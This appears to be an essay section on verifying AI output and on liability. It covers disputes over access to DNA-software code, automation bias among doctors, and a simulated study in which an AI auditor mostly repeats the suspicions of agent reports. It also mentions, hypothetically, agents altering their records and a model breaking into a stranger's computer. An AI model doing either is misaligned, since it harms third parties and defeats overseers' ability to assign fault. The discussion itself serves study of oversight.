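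Defendants have asked to see the source code, and courts have disagreed about whether they need it. In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania appeals court allowed TrueAllele evidence, reasoning that scientists can validate a program without its code. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court overturned an order to disclose the code. It treated the code as a trade secret and held that the defendant hadn't shown he needed it.

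In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence access to TrueAllele's code. The trial judge still had to decide whether the program was reliable enough to use, and the appeals court thought the defence couldn't test that properly without independent scrutiny of the code. A protective order would keep the code from competitors by limiting who may see it and what they may do with it.

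An earlier federal case suggests that the New Jersey court was right. In 2016 a judge in New York ordered the city's medical examiner to disclose the code of its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. A defence expert found that the program discarded some data under certain conditions, which its published description didn't mention. The laboratory defended the program, but outsiders hadn't learned about the discarded data from its validation tests.

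Comparing two programs can also expose a problem. In a New York murder case that year, TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result on a sample, while STRmix's result implicated the defendant. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory hadn't done its own tests of the program.

Source code would help a defendant less if the result came from a neural network, because the code doesn't contain what the network has learned. To give him the same chance to contest the result, a court would have to let his experts run the network on cases they choose.

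### Doctors who follow AI advice

Doctors decide what to do with an AI's advice, so they have more control than a sub-postmaster did. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors, adopted a policy on AI. According to *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), the policy makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. The federation accepts that doctors may be unable to explain how an AI reached its recommendation, but still expects them to justify their own decisions.

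Ashoo, a doctor, divides verifying an AI's medical advice into three steps. The doctor has to confirm that the cited studies exist and contain what the AI claims, that the AI interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. The first step is quick. If the advice rests on five studies, and reading each properly takes half an hour, the other two steps take at least two and a half hours, and a doctor with that much time may not need the AI.

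Experiments suggest that doctors often miss an AI's mistakes even in short, well-defined tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard categories of suspicion after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, a 30% error rate that is probably far higher than a hospital would tolerate.

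*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial from Pakistan. Forty-four physicians, each with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group was given the original advice, and the other was given advice with deliberate errors in three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians consulted the advice. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

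Ashoo concludes that the training made no difference, but the trial can't show this, because everyone in it had received the training. It does show that 20 hours of training isn't enough to prevent the problem.

Warnings may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light based on the average rating of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. But other models probably notice a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves, so the light may be green when all the models share a mistake.

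The order in which doctors see the evidence matters too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study of skin diagnosis in which clinicians deferred more to the AI when its answer came first. A hospital could ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, though this would use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

These results make the medical boards' policy look partly like a moral crumple zone. It's fair to hold a doctor responsible if she ignores an obvious contradiction between the AI's advice and the patient's symptoms, but much less fair to blame her alone for a mistake that most experienced colleagues would have missed, especially if the hospital bought the system and gave her five minutes per patient. The hospital is better placed to test the system beforehand, and should answer for choosing it.

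### Auditors that repeat what they hear

After an accident, somebody has to work out where the mistake began before the right person can answer or pay for it. If the work passed through AI agents at several companies, another AI may investigate. In *Audit Without Verification* (September 2026), Arslan simulated this arrangement and found that the auditor mostly passed on the agents' own suspicions.

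Arslan simulated a supply chain with six steps, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. An AI agent handled each step and filed a report. In half of the runs, the program introduced a defect at one of the first five steps, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures. Arslan ran the simulation 57,600 times with agents based on GPT-4.1 mini and 57,600 times with agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The results didn't support Arslan's prediction that telling agents they shared responsibility would make them report fewer problems, and that this effect would grow as more companies took part.

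A different model, Qwen3-30B, then acted as the auditor and had to name the step where the defect began. In 95% of runs it chose a step that at least one agent had suggested. In 59.5% of the GPT runs that Arslan examined, no agent had suggested the right step. The auditor found it in 4.1% of these, compared with 20% for a random guess among the five possible steps. When the auditor read the original documents instead of the agents' reports, it found the right step in 60.3% of the same runs.

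To find out why, Arslan deleted one phrase from each report, which named the step where the agent suspected that the defect began. The agents' observations stayed the same. The table gives how often the auditor named the right step:

| Agents | Right step among their suggestions? | With the phrase | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
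| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

Deleting the phrase helps when the agents are wrong but hurts when they are right. If $w$ is the share of runs where no agent suggests the right step, the average change in accuracy for the GPT agents is

$$41.2w - 14.7(1-w)$$

percentage points, which is positive when $w$ is above about 26%. For the Claude agents the threshold is about 25% and the actual share was 27%, so deleting the phrase made almost no difference overall.

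Better auditors had the same weakness. When the GPT agents' suggestions were wrong, GPT-5 found the right step in 5.0% of runs with the phrase and 28.1% without it. Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 13.5% of runs with the phrase and 52.5% without it. In a second simulation, about software development, deleting the phrase helped even more when the agents were wrong and did no clear harm when they were right.

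Arslan also tested runs without any defect, after telling the auditor that there might not be one. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent company in 34.4% of the GPT runs and 62.6% of the Claude runs. When every agent had stayed silent, it blamed nobody in any of 7,996 runs. Arslan treats this as evidence that the auditor almost never raises an alarm itself. But silence was the right response in those runs, so a better test would be how often the auditor stays silent when every agent has missed a real defect.

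The companies were simulated, and Arslan planned the experiment with the deleted phrase only after the original prediction had failed. But the effect was large and appeared with several auditors, so it is still a serious warning. If a court relied on such an audit to decide who was liable, it could make an innocent company pay. A company under investigation should at least be able to have someone examine the original documents.

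### What current rules require

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, notice when they may be relying on it too much, override it and stop it. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for hiring and similar uses, and in August 2027 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025, and the Council and the European Parliament backed new dates of December 2027 and August 2028 respectively for the two groups. So in December 2026 these duties probably don't yet bind companies that use AI for hiring, and certainly don't bind hospitals that use AI to read scans.

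Article 14 assumes that people can recognise when to override a result, though it doesn't require them to check every one. The mammogram experiment suggests that even experts often can't tell when to override. For systems that identify people from a distance, such as face recognition, the Act generally also requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. They can do this by comparing two photographs, although the same resemblance may fool both checkers. Nobody could verify the choice of a chemotherapy plan this way, so useful oversight there would mean deciding in advance which patients the system has a good enough record with.

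In the United States, the proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 covers machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, such evidence would have to meet the same reliability requirements as expert testimony. The side offering it would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The rule's text, as reproduced by the bar association CABA, exempts "simple scientific instruments".

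The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) reported in December that the proposed federal Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence was out for public comment. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* describes the law professor Andrea Roth's suggestion to replace "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", so that the rule wouldn't cover ordinary records such as emails. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to present AI evidence without an expert. Roth replied that courts already allow this. Under the normal procedure for federal rules, the federal rule couldn't take effect before December 2027. Utah has its own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, which Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026) lists as effective from 6 March 2026.

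Rule 707 also assumes that somebody can establish reliability, but it puts the burden on the side that wants to use the evidence. If nobody can show that an AI's summary of 400,000 emails is reliable, the judge should exclude it. Under the English presumption, by contrast, the defendant loses if he can't find the fault. Rule 707's weakness is that the vendor may supply most of the evidence of reliability, and without an expert witness the other side has nobody to question about it. Probable Futures, a research project, told the Ministry of Justice that a defendant could hardly rebut the English presumption for a black-box system. He would have similar trouble contesting the vendor's tests under Rule 707 unless the court gave him access to the system.

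The draft SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, so access would no longer depend on an invitation like the one METR received. In early December 2026 the proposal was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

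A liability clause like this applies whether or not the developer could have checked the model's action beforehand. If a model breaks into a stranger's computer, the computer's owner can seek compensation even if nobody could have predicted the attack. She would still have to show which model did it, which could be difficult if agents from several companies were involved or had altered their records. The clause would also do little for a patient who received a bad chemotherapy plan, because her problem is proving that the plan was bad.

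Caputo proposes a different standard for courts that review decisions by government agencies. Under "deference to audit", judges would give weight to an agency's use of AI if the agency had properly tested the system for quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit could cover thousands of decisions, so this would take far less work than examining each one. For this to work, auditors must be able to obtain the right answers for a fair sample of cases, and they must do more than repeat the agency's own conclusions. Even after a good audit, some people will need an official to decide their claim again. If a system decides 100,000 benefit claims and is right about 97% of them, about 3,000 people receive the wrong decision.
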